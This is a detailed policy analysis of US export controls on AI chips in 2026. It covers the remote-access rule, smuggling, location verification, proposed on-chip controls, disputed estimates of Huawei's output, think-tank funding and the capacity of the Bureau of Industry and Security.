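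On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. That is compatible with large-scale smuggling, because a manufacturer can sell legally to a distributor and know little about where the chips go two sales later. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China.

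### Rented chips

The United States did not restrict remote access to chips for years because its export law was written for goods, software and technology that leave the country. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The customer sends in data and gets back results, but never receives the chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Shanghai. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

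The company would have needed a licence to import the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, because the 2023 rule covers companies with Chinese parents anywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. But the guidance let genuine data-centre operators continue, until further notice, to use the chips they already had, and it didn't cover renting.

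#### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are based or have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

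An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

Nvidia's B300, a current chip, performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

13,500 × 4 = 54,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 B300s

A data centre could fit 220 B300s into 28 servers. The limit is fixed, so as chips get faster, Chinese customers will be able to rent fewer of them without a licence. They can still do serious work below the limit. For example, 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in about five months.

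Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as one system. An operator that rents 100 H100s to Chinese customers at each of ten linked sites would exceed the limit, with a total of 15.8 million TPP. The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that bought chips for local customers can need a licence if it later wants to rent them to Chinese customers above the limit.

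BIS has no direct way to cut off a customer in a foreign data centre, so it relies on the operator's need for more chips. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat should work well on a company that plans to expand, but badly if the company already has all the chips it wants.

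The new licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil addresses diversion more directly because it lets the government examine a sale before the chips leave. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

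#### Objections and early effects

Much of the early criticism concerns how the rule counts computing power. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the definition of linked sites to be important issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. An operator with many sites may have to keep the chips its Chinese customers use separate from the rest, which would leave some chips idle when demand shifts.

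The firm also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute, because operators could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Companies could not raise these objections beforehand because BIS put the rule into effect before asking for comments.

The rule affected trade within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Nanos and colleagues say Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for similar projects. The rule has slowed both legitimate and suspicious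 projects, although deliveries may resume once companies get licences.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The defence bill's licence requirement for remote access could close this gap, depending on its final wording. A second gap is that the rule exempts recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users and are a large part of what Chinese internet companies do abroad. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator would have to know what its customers are running.

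#### Why inspectors can't rely on satellites

A data centre at the rule's limit of 760 H100s would be very hard to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need large cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on such small buildings. That threshold is about 13 times the rule's limit, and the evidence for it comes from a single analysis. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

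Electricity records help only a little in tracking chips. A thousand H100-equivalents draw about one megawatt, but somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use at least that much, and factories and hospitals also use power around the clock.

Officials will therefore depend mainly on operators' billing records, which may not show who ultimately owns a customer.

### Checking a chip's location

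The most developed technical proposal against chip smuggling is location verification, a remote check that a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted computer called a landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

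maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. In practice it will be closer, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays.

Suppose a company has a licence to use its chips in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in three milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, so the three-millisecond reply rules out Hong Kong and mainland China. Several landmarks can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

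A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or in Singapore on a congested network. The method is also imprecise near borders. In northern Vietnam, a one-millisecond reply may not show which side of the Chinese border a chip is on.

Some chips won't respond to checks because they are broken, in storage or disconnected for security reasons. If 1% of a million chips failed to respond on a given day, officials would have 10,000 cases to explain. They would need to combine the checks with a register of chips and visits to the most suspicious sites.

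The result is also only as reliable as the protection of the secret key. The signature shows that the reply came from a device that holds the key, so anyone who copied the key out of the chip could have a different device answer from the approved location. The owner of a smuggled chip can try to extract the key in a private building for years, which is a harder attack than most commercial security features have to withstand.

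Location checks do nothing about remote access. A chip in Malaysia with a Chinese customer would pass every one of them.

Software checks look cheap compared with the trade they protect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has the security features needed to sign a reply. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could use this method to estimate the location of customers' chips. This is strong evidence that the basic method is practical, although customers who intend to smuggle chips won't choose to install the software.

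### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require advanced AI chips to have location verification before export, using methods that were already feasible. Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. BIS could also keep a record of each chip's location and user.

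The bill would then have the Commerce and Defense departments spend up to a year studying further security features, including their costs and weaknesses, and decide whether to require any of them. The version in the pending defence bill may differ in detail.

Supporters can point to the cheap software method as proof that 180 days is realistic for a simple check. That is too short for new hardware, since designing and manufacturing a chip takes years. Whether the deadline is practical therefore depends on how much tampering the first version would have to withstand. Software would probably catch a distributor that secretly resells chips, but a well-funded buyer with a good laboratory would be much harder to stop.

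In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement against building "kill switches" and secret access into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It compared such proposals to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. The government abandoned the device after researchers found flaws in it.

The comparison fits a remote off-switch better than location verification, which doesn't give anyone access to a customer's data or a way to stop the chip. But any compulsory function that communicates externally gives attackers another target. Customers may also suspect that a government that starts with location checks will ask for more later, and the bill's study of further features gives them some reason to.

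Chinese officials have already raised this fear. When they summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed hidden flaws in the H20, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Their alarm may have been partly for show, since Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the H20. If tracking pushes legal Chinese buyers to Huawei, that will matter little to people who want to keep American chips out of China, but it will be a setback for those who want China to depend on them. The more serious commercial risk is that customers in friendly countries come to distrust American chips, although they have few alternatives while Huawei can't meet demand at home.

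### Which on-chip controls exist

Some proposals go well beyond tracking location. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor computing or enforce rules about it and rates how ready each one is. The ratings are based on published work, not new tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one.

| Readiness | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, analysis of customs data, site inspections | Incomplete coverage; inspections take a lot of work |
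| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal timing, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers | Tampering, and customers who spread work over several providers |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches | No design yet shown to withstand a determined government |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs by several governments, built-in limits on connections between chips | No working prototype |

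Most of the methods that work now monitor the chip from outside. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That could help an operator tell training from a recommendation system, but the customers in the tests weren't trying to disguise their work. Nobody has measured how often such software would fail if customers tried to evade it.

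Counting operations on the chip would be more useful to a regulator, because it would show directly whether a customer had trained a model above a threshold. The H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults and measure performance, but they are a poor basis for enforcement because the software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

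A built-in off-switch would work through temporary licences. The chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each of which would stop part of the chip from working unless an authority renewed its licence. One design uses 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip isn't the main obstacle. It is harder to stop the chip's owner from tampering with the blocks and to decide who may issue the licences, since many governments would refuse to buy chips that Washington could turn off.

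Researchers are also studying milder limits, such as slowing chips down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80% on some AI calculations, with very little extra circuitry. They designed this to slow down an AI system that was behaving dangerously, not to track chips, and they assumed that nobody could alter the hardware. A smuggler who has the chip might be able to, so their results are of little use so far for judging export enforcement.

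The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a feature built into every new chip would cover most computing power within two years, but older chips without it would still be the obvious ones to smuggle. Koopmanschap and Barten find that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, a high share for public data. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million of the remaining 4.5 million might still be untraced after further work, enough for several very large hidden clusters.

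### How to tell if tracking works

A random audit would be the most direct test. Officials would choose exported chips from a register, request a signed reply from each one, and then visit the sites to check that the machines contained them. If more than 1% were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Buyers must have no say in which chips officials check or when. In a country with 500,000 chips, even 1% missing would be 5,000 chips, so officials should take larger samples where they suspect diversion.

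Before anyone relies on location checks, an independent team with plenty of money and time should also try to make several chips in a laboratory appear to be somewhere else. Publishing the cost of a successful attack would be more useful than declaring the system secure. Smugglers will look for another method if it costs $1 million to deceive the check for one chip worth $25,000. But if one attack works on every chip of the same model, the system will fail as soon as someone sells the technique.

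Trade data will provide some evidence in early 2027. If the expensive servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures were AI servers on their way to China, their number should fall sharply now that Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipments. A continued rise in the price of Nvidia servers in China would suggest that fewer chips were getting through. If the trade through Southeast Asia collapsed but Chinese prices fell, smugglers might have found another route, although more chips from Huawei or more legal imports could also lower prices.

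The deadline of 17 February 2027 will provide information about rented chips only if BIS publishes how many operators applied for licences and how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies. Auditors could then compare these totals with the operators' bills and electricity use. A small total could mean that Chinese customers had left or that operators had not disclosed them, and only the audits would show which.

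## Whether governments know enough to act

Officials can use audits to find out where chips are, but to write a good rule they also have to work out what makes a chip useful, who could supply a substitute and how buyers will respond. Companies that gain or lose from the rule hold most of the relevant facts.

A limit on the wrong specification fails quickly, as when Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to fit American rules. Chipmaking machines pose a similar problem. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ASML's older NXT:1980 can make 7nm-class chips, yet China could still import it, even for some of SMIC's factories.

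Advance notice can also weaken a restriction. BIS announced its restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks to China in between. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the four weeks' notice gave China enough memory for about 875,000 of these chips, more than all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. BIS knew the risk, because it had defended the suddenness of its 2022 rule by saying that delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile.

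Before writing a rule, an official should be able to answer at least these questions:

- Which specification makes the product useful for the purpose that worries the government, and how cheaply could a designer change it?
- Who else could supply a substitute, and how soon?
- How many chips could the target country make if imports stopped?
- How much could buyers stockpile before the rule takes effect?
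- Who can check compliance, and from which records?
- What will the rule cost companies at home and in allied countries, and how might the target country retaliate?

Nvidia knows better than any official which features its customers would miss, but it also wants to keep selling to them. BIS can require American companies to answer surveys about their supply chains, as it did for older types of chip in 2024. It can't make SMIC disclose its yield, so it has to estimate what Chinese factories produce.

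### How to estimate a country's chip output

Analysts infer how many wafers a factory processes from satellite images, company accounts, interviews and the factory's machine purchases. They then estimate how many working chips those wafers yield.

AI chips = wafers × candidates per wafer × yield × share that survive packaging ÷ processors per chip

A candidate is a complete processor on the wafer, whether or not it works. The standard formula for the number of candidates uses the wafer's diameter, d, and the processor's area, S.

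candidates ≈ (π × d²) ÷ (4 × S) − (π × d) ÷ √(2 × S)

The first part divides the area of the wafer by the area of a processor. The second subtracts the incomplete processors around the edge. For the H100's processor, at 814 square millimetres on a 300-millimetre wafer:

86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63 candidates

Yield is harder to estimate. *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*, published by the German research institute MERICS, puts it at about 60% for large AI chips from the world's leading manufacturers, compared with the 40% reported for Huawei's 910C. A factory would get about 126,000 working H100-sized processors from 10,000 wafers at a 20% yield, 252,000 at 40% and 378,000 at 60%. Two analysts who agree about everything except yield can therefore differ threefold in their estimates of how many working chips a factory makes.

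The 910C needs more steps because it contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each. About 80 of these processors fit on a wafer. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* gives the bank's estimate that SMIC would process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Huawei's AI chips, with a yield of 30% by the end of the year. That comes to 84,000 wafers a year, or 6.7 million processors before defective ones are removed. The table assumes that SMIC uses all the wafers for the 910C and that three-quarters of the chips survive packaging. It ignores memory wasted in failed packages.

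| Yield | Working processors | 910Cs after packaging | Output with 2 million memory stacks | Output with 6 million memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 million | 500,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 30% | 2.0 million | 760,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 40% | 2.7 million | 1.0 million | 250,000 | 750,000 |

With only 2 million stacks of memory, yield does not affect output, so an official would learn nothing about it by refining the yield estimate. Memory and packaging often limit output outside China too. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production.

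### The dispute over Huawei's output in 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* explains that the figure covered only Huawei's Ascend chips, not all Chinese AI chips.

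Several outside estimates were three or four times higher. According to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), the Japanese bank Mizuho had predicted shipments of 700,000 a month earlier. The *Wall Street Journal* put planned deliveries at more than 800,000, TrendForce reported. In September Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C, and called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

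Much of the difference probably comes from foreign parts. TSMC had made about 2.9 million processors that ended up with Huawei. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips, which have one processor each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two. That total of 1.85 million is more than the roughly 1.3 million Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 combined. An estimate of SMIC's output would therefore be a poor guide to how many chips Huawei could sell.

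CSIS had already drawn attention to this stockpile. It started with 2 million processors from TSMC, calculated that they would make a million 910Cs at two per chip, and assumed that a quarter would fail in packaging. That left about 750,000, the total in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* found the CSIS study useful on the stockpiling but criticised several inaccuracies. An advantage of the calculation is that critics can see each step and replace any number they doubt.

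Memory could also explain the gap. An analyst who assumed that Huawei had only Chinese HBM would get a figure close to Kessler's, however many processors were available. Mixed-up units add to the confusion. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported plans for 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double the 2025 number, and for up to 1.6 million processors across the whole Ascend line. A reader could take 300,000, 600,000 or 1.6 million as "Huawei's output". BIS hasn't published the calculation behind Kessler's number, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS left out foreign parts deliberately or by mistake.

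Later evidence supports the higher estimates. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI puts production at 800,000 and cites a teardown that found TSMC processors and South Korean memory inside the 910C. Kessler's number might still be right for chips made entirely in China, but Chinese developers can use a chip regardless of where its parts were made.

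Even counts made after the event disagree. IDC puts the 2025 total for all Chinese companies at 1.65 million chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million for 2026, an increase of 136%, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips for cloud data centres, which may explain part of the difference.

Outside experts also make mistakes. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate for that year, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 because it thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, half of them designed around slower memory. SemiAnalysis was nearly right about the supply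 of Chinese HBM, but didn't foresee that Huawei would redesign its product to need less of it. It predicted enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000.

The error made little difference to the broad comparison with the United States. McGuire calculates that even 800,000 chips would have given Huawei computing power equal to only about 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025. The error matters much more for enforcement. If Huawei can make only 200,000 chips, the controls seem to be working. If it ships 800,000 using processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, officials have two large gaps in the controls to close.

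### Analysts outside government

Much of the detailed public work on these questions comes from a small number of organisations.

| Organisation | Work on chips and compute | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | Maps of the supply chain; Chinese military purchases | Open Philanthropy and other foundations |
| CSIS, Washington | Analysis of the 2022 controls; Huawei's stockpiles | Companies, governments and foundations |
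| CNAS, Washington | Smuggling estimates; security features for chips | Foundations, companies and governments |
| RAND, California | Comparisons of American and Chinese AI | Mainly the US government; Open Philanthropy for some AI work |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Washington | Location verification | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI, Britain | Compute thresholds and the theory of compute governance | Open Philanthropy and other donors |
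| Epoch AI | Data on training runs, chip sales and data centres | Open Philanthropy; some paid work for companies |
| SemiAnalysis | Estimates of factories, memory and smuggling | Subscriptions and consulting |

CSET had perhaps the most direct route into policy. In 2021 its researcher Saif Khan recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China. Khan and a colleague, Tarun Chhabra, worked in the Biden White House, which produced the controls of October 2022. The government doesn't publish its internal discussions, so the influence of the papers is hard to separate from that of the people who wrote them.

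Other studies have a visible link to a particular rule. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, made the discovery behind BIS's foundry rule of January 2025. IAPS researchers worked on the kind of location check that the Chip Security Act would require.

#### Who pays, and whether it matters

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to set up CSET in 2019. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy also paid for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. It had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's order on AI, including reporting requirements.

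Critics object that one donor with strong views about catastrophic risk, Dustin Moskovitz, funds many of the groups that advise on it. These groups cite each other, so papers that agree may be less independent than they look. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which supports chip controls.

RAND replied that its donors don't determine its findings. The organisation that placed the fellows said it didn't tell them what to advise. Outsiders can't easily check these replies, since a donor can influence research just by choosing whom to fund. A better defence is that the groups reach different conclusions. RAND, for example, predicted that Chinese models would catch up despite the controls, and researchers at GovAI and elsewhere disagree about whether to restrict compute at all. Without Open Philanthropy's money, officials would probably have relied more on the industry, since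 few other donors were paying for this work before 2022.

Industry money raises a similar problem. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobby openly for their own interests. Companies also fund think tanks, including some that criticise export controls, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. CSIS and CNAS take money from companies and governments that have a stake in the rules, and both say they keep control of their conclusions. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors in the companies it writes about.

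An estimate's method is more useful to a reader judging it than a list of its donors. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for smuggled compute and explains why its estimate differs from others. Some of SemiAnalysis's numbers rest on private data, so customers and officials have to judge them mainly by the company's past record.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $235 million in the 2026 financial year, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. It recently settled one case, against the toolmaker Applied Materials, for more than that. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials abroad. He said its resources were "spread too thin" and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger".

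Those 25 officials cover every product BIS controls, in every country. CNAS pointed out in 2023 that one officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region at the centre of most recent smuggling cases. The licensing division has 218 employees for more than 30,000 applications a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Even if they all did nothing but review applications, each application would get less than two working days of one employee's time.

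BIS is short of long-term workforce planning as well as money. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and the number of funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS had last planned its workforce across the whole agency in 2016, long before it had to regulate AI chips. It works out its staffing needs one year at a time, so it has no settled plan for how many chip engineers it will need.

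The same audit found that BIS keeps information about licence applications in several classified and unclassified systems. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the applications but don't have ready access to all of this information. BIS had also removed licence conditions that the other departments thought they had agreed. BIS said these conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard terms. GAO made four recommendations, and the Commerce Department accepted them all. In December 2025 the department said it didn't plan to respond further, and all four remain open.

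Political support for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been erratic. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million from the agency, about a tenth of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Within months, the agency requested $303 million and more than twice as many officers abroad in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Its budget had been about $191 million, based on Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and Congress granted about two-fifths of the requested increase.

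Kessler can point to tougher enforcement, with penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few large cases dominate such totals. The design-software company Cadence alone received a $95 million penalty. Higher fines may deter companies, but they don't measure what share of violations BIS detects.

Knowing about a violation doesn't guarantee action either. In November 2026 CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported claims by former officials that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If their allegations are right, more analysts would not have solved the problem.

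The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access, which raises doubts about who makes the decisions. Their role may be justified, since the White House can settle disputes between departments and the Treasury has long experience of tracing company ownership for sanctions, which is useful when a Chinese parent company uses a subsidiary in Singapore to hide its involvement. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers exporters' questions and decides how to apply the limit of 12 million TPP in individual cases. BIS didn't say in its announcement how much its staff contributed. If its engineers had little part in choosing the limit, the government made poor use of the few specialists it has.

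### The European Union, Britain and Japan

In the European Union, different bodies hold the expertise and the powers. National governments issue export licences, so the Dutch government deals with ASML while the European Commission mainly coordinates. The EU Chips Act requires the Commission and member states to monitor the chip supply chain, but the Commission can force companies to provide information only after the EU has formally declared a supply crisis, which is too late to learn how the industry works. The Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025, supervises the developers of large models. This work requires some knowledge of training compute but not of chip factories.

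Britain's Export Control Joint Unit licenses exports with advice from several departments. The country's greater strength is its AI Security Institute, which has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute shows that a government can hire specialists even though companies pay far more, if it gives them interesting work and some freedom from normal civil service rules. But the institute mostly tests AI models, and Britain has no body of similar size that works on chips.

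Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) handles both export controls and subsidies for chipmakers, so its officials talk to the industry constantly. They can also call on the Center for Information on Security Trade Control, a non-profit founded in 1989 after Toshiba Machine illegally sold advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. The centre helps companies work out whether their products need a licence and passes their views to the government. METI probably learns more from companies this way than BIS does, but it has a conflict of interest. It funds the chipmaker Rapidus and wants Japanese toolmakers to prosper, but it also decides which of the toolmakers' sales to block. Japanese ministries also move officials to new jobs every few years, which makes it harder to build deep expertise.

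The Netherlands and Japan know a great deal about the machines their own companies make, and the United States knows more about chip design and smuggling. Sharing this knowledge would help all three but would be difficult, because much of it is commercially confidential and the governments disagree about how strict the controls should be.

### Proposed reforms and their costs

The largest proposal is to expand BIS. BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full amount, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. Supporters of expansion range from the conservative Heritage Foundation to Americans for Responsible Innovation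 (2026), which favours more AI regulation.

Most of the new money would go to enforcement. BIS wants 290 more agents and 23 support staff for nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per position. Lutnick told Congress that higher fines would cover the cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is possible after a year with several large settlements, but an agency that depended on fines would have a reason to pursue rich American companies ahead of small smugglers who can't pay.

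The request includes only 38 specialised engineers, for $11.7 million, about 5% of the increase. They would support criminal cases and decide how the rules apply to particular products. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* observes that the budget does little to help companies get licences. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, adds that the Commerce Department has had less contact with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. This reduces the risk that companies will shape the rules in their own favour, but it also gives officials less access to the people who know the technology best.

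A small analysis unit would address that problem more directly. Twenty specialists would cost around $6 million a year if each cost about $308,000, as the proposed engineers would. That is less than 2% of either bill's total. They could maintain estimates of Chinese output, test draft limits by trying to design a chip that avoids them, and compare earlier forecasts with what happened. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion when the government restricted the H20, so a unit that prevented one badly designed rule could easily be worth its cost. Recruiting the specialists would be the hard part, because Nvidia and the investment firms want the same people.

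BIS could also improve its data systems. In 2022 CSIS recommended giving it about $45 million a year in extra funding, partly for software that could search trade records and company registers for signs of smuggling. GAO's proposals to plan the workforce and give other departments full access to licence files would cost less, but they need leaders who want to carry them out.

Congress could also require more outside advice. A bill introduced in June would create technical advisory committees as part of wider changes to licensing (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). BIS has used such committees for decades, but their members tend to come from the companies it regulates. A new committee would therefore add more if it included academics and independent engineers who disclosed their funding.

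Paying informers would give officials facts that no outside analyst can get. An employee of a distributor, for example, may know exactly where a shipment went. The House Appropriations Committee's bill allows BIS to spend money on rewards under the export control law. The separate Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fine, so the government would pay only when a tip led to a penalty. But some tips will be false or malicious, and investigators who already have more leads than they can handle would have to check them.

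Finally, BIS could publish its estimates of foreign chip output as ranges and define clearly what they count. The main risk is that China might work out how the United States gets its information. But BIS could state whether an estimate covers finished chips or processors, and whether it includes foreign parts, without revealing its sources. A sentence stating this would have settled much of the argument over Kessler's figure of 200,000.
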